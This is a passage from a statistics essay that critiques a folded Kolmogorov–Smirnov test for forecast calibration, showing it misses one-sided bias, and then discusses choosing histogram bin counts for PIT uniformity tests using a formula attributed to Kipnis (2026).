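However, the folded values no longer show on which side of the median an outcome fell. The folded KS test can therefore miss one-sided departures, although Valentin states in a figure caption that it detects departures in any direction. If every outcome lands above its forecast median, with PIT values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the folded values are exactly uniform, and the test accepts forecasts that are too low every time.

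Most of the effect of a bias in a normal forecast also cancels, though less completely. When the forecast mean is too low, the central interval loses outcomes at the top and gains nearly as many at the bottom. The net loss is proportional to the square of the bias, whereas the gap in the ordinary empirical distribution function is roughly proportional to the bias itself.

| Bias, in standard deviations | Largest gap, PIT values | Largest gap, folded values | Forecasts guaranteeing even odds, PIT values | Forecasts guaranteeing even odds, folded values |
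|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 1,160 | 317,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.099 | 0.015 | 190 | 8,250 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.058 | 48 | 550 |

Valentin's one-sided version of the folded test rejects only when coverage is too low, because intervals that are too wide are merely cautious, while intervals that are too narrow can be dangerous. A large enough bias will make this test reject a normal forecast with the right spread, because an interval centred in the wrong place always covers less than it should, which pushes folded values towards 1. This contradicts Valentin's argument that bias does not push folded values towards 1, and the paper's description of the test as effectively insensitive to bias, which it presents as an advantage.

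In Valentin's weather example, a simple model fitted to the previous 30 days forecast the daily high temperature for each day of 2016. The KS test on the ordinary PIT values rejected the forecasts with a p-value of 0.001, but the one-sided folded test accepted them. Valentin attributes the rejection to a small bias in the mean. But a p-value of 0.001 implies a gap of about 0.10. A bias would have to be about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.8 °C, to produce that gap, and the average forecast was within 0.1 °C of the average temperature. Skewed errors are a likelier explanation. If the model is a little off in one direction on most days and far off in the other on a few, the mean can be right while the median is wrong.

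Separate tests at 18 coverage levels also rejected the forecasts for too little coverage, mainly in the wide intervals. Valentin takes the folded test's acceptance of the forecasts as a sign that it is the better test, but the KS band is widest, relative to chance variation, in the wide intervals, where safety matters most. With 365 forecasts, the one-sided band allows coverage to fall short by 0.064 at every level. A 99 percent interval should miss about 4 outcomes in 365, but it could miss 27 without crossing the band. If the forecasts were correct, the chance of that many misses would be far below one in a billion.

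Two of Valentin's other suggestions address known weaknesses of the test. One is to widen the band by a tolerance, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, so that the test does not reject a forecast over a trivial fault just because the sample is very large. The other is to sort the forecasts into 3 to 10 groups by predicted spread and test each group, which would expose forecasts that are too narrow on turbulent days and too wide on calm ones.

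### How many bins

Small errors of alternating sign still cancel in both the ordinary and the folded KS test. A histogram with narrow bins can detect them, but each bin then holds few outcomes. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives a formula for this trade-off.

The formula measures the fault by ε, the total area between the density of the PIT values and the flat line at 1. If ε is 0.2, a tenth of the outcomes would have to move to make the histogram flat. With n outcomes, N equal bins and O_j outcomes in bin j, the test statistic is

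T = √(N/2)/n × the sum over all bins of [(O_j − n/N)² − O_j]

Chance alone makes the squared difference about as large as the count, so subtracting O_j leaves an average of about zero when the forecasts are calibrated. The standard deviation is about 1. For the hardest fault of size ε, the average of T is approximately

u = n × ε² / √(2N)

Statisticians had long known that the number of outcomes needed grows in proportion to √N/ε². Several tests share that rate and still differ in power. Kipnis's contribution is the constant, which turns the rate into a usable number. The smallest achievable sum of the two error probabilities, rejecting correct forecasts and accepting faulty ones, is 2Φ(−u/2). Setting that sum to 10 percent and solving for N gives the largest number of bins a tester can afford:

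N = n² × ε⁴ / 21.6

In Kipnis's example, the density of the PIT values rises and falls by 20 percent around the flat line in 50 complete cycles. This gives ε = 0.127, and with 5,000 outcomes the formula allows up to 303 bins. With far fewer bins, each would contain whole cycles, and the surpluses and shortages inside it would cancel. With many more, random variation in the counts would hide the pattern. The average of T for this fault is largest at about 185 bins, but a tester who doesn't know the fault in advance can't find that optimum.

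The KS test has almost no power to detect this departure from uniformity with 5,000 outcomes. The largest gap between the CDF of these PIT values and the 45-degree line is 0.0006, while the test's band extends 0.019 on each side. By Massey's bound, it would take about 4.6 million outcomes to guarantee a 50% chance of rejection.

The formula allows far fewer bins for the samples that bank supervisors and macroeconomists have. For 250 trading days and a fault with ε = 0.2, it allows only 4, although this figure is rough because the approximation assumes many bins. The usual 20-bin histogram is too fine to guarantee detection of such a fault.

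Fine bins also reduce power against the simple faults most common in forecasts. If the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger than forecast, the test with 303 bins needs about 1,800 forecasts to have a 50 percent chance of detecting the error. This is more than the KS test needs and about seven times as many as Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test.
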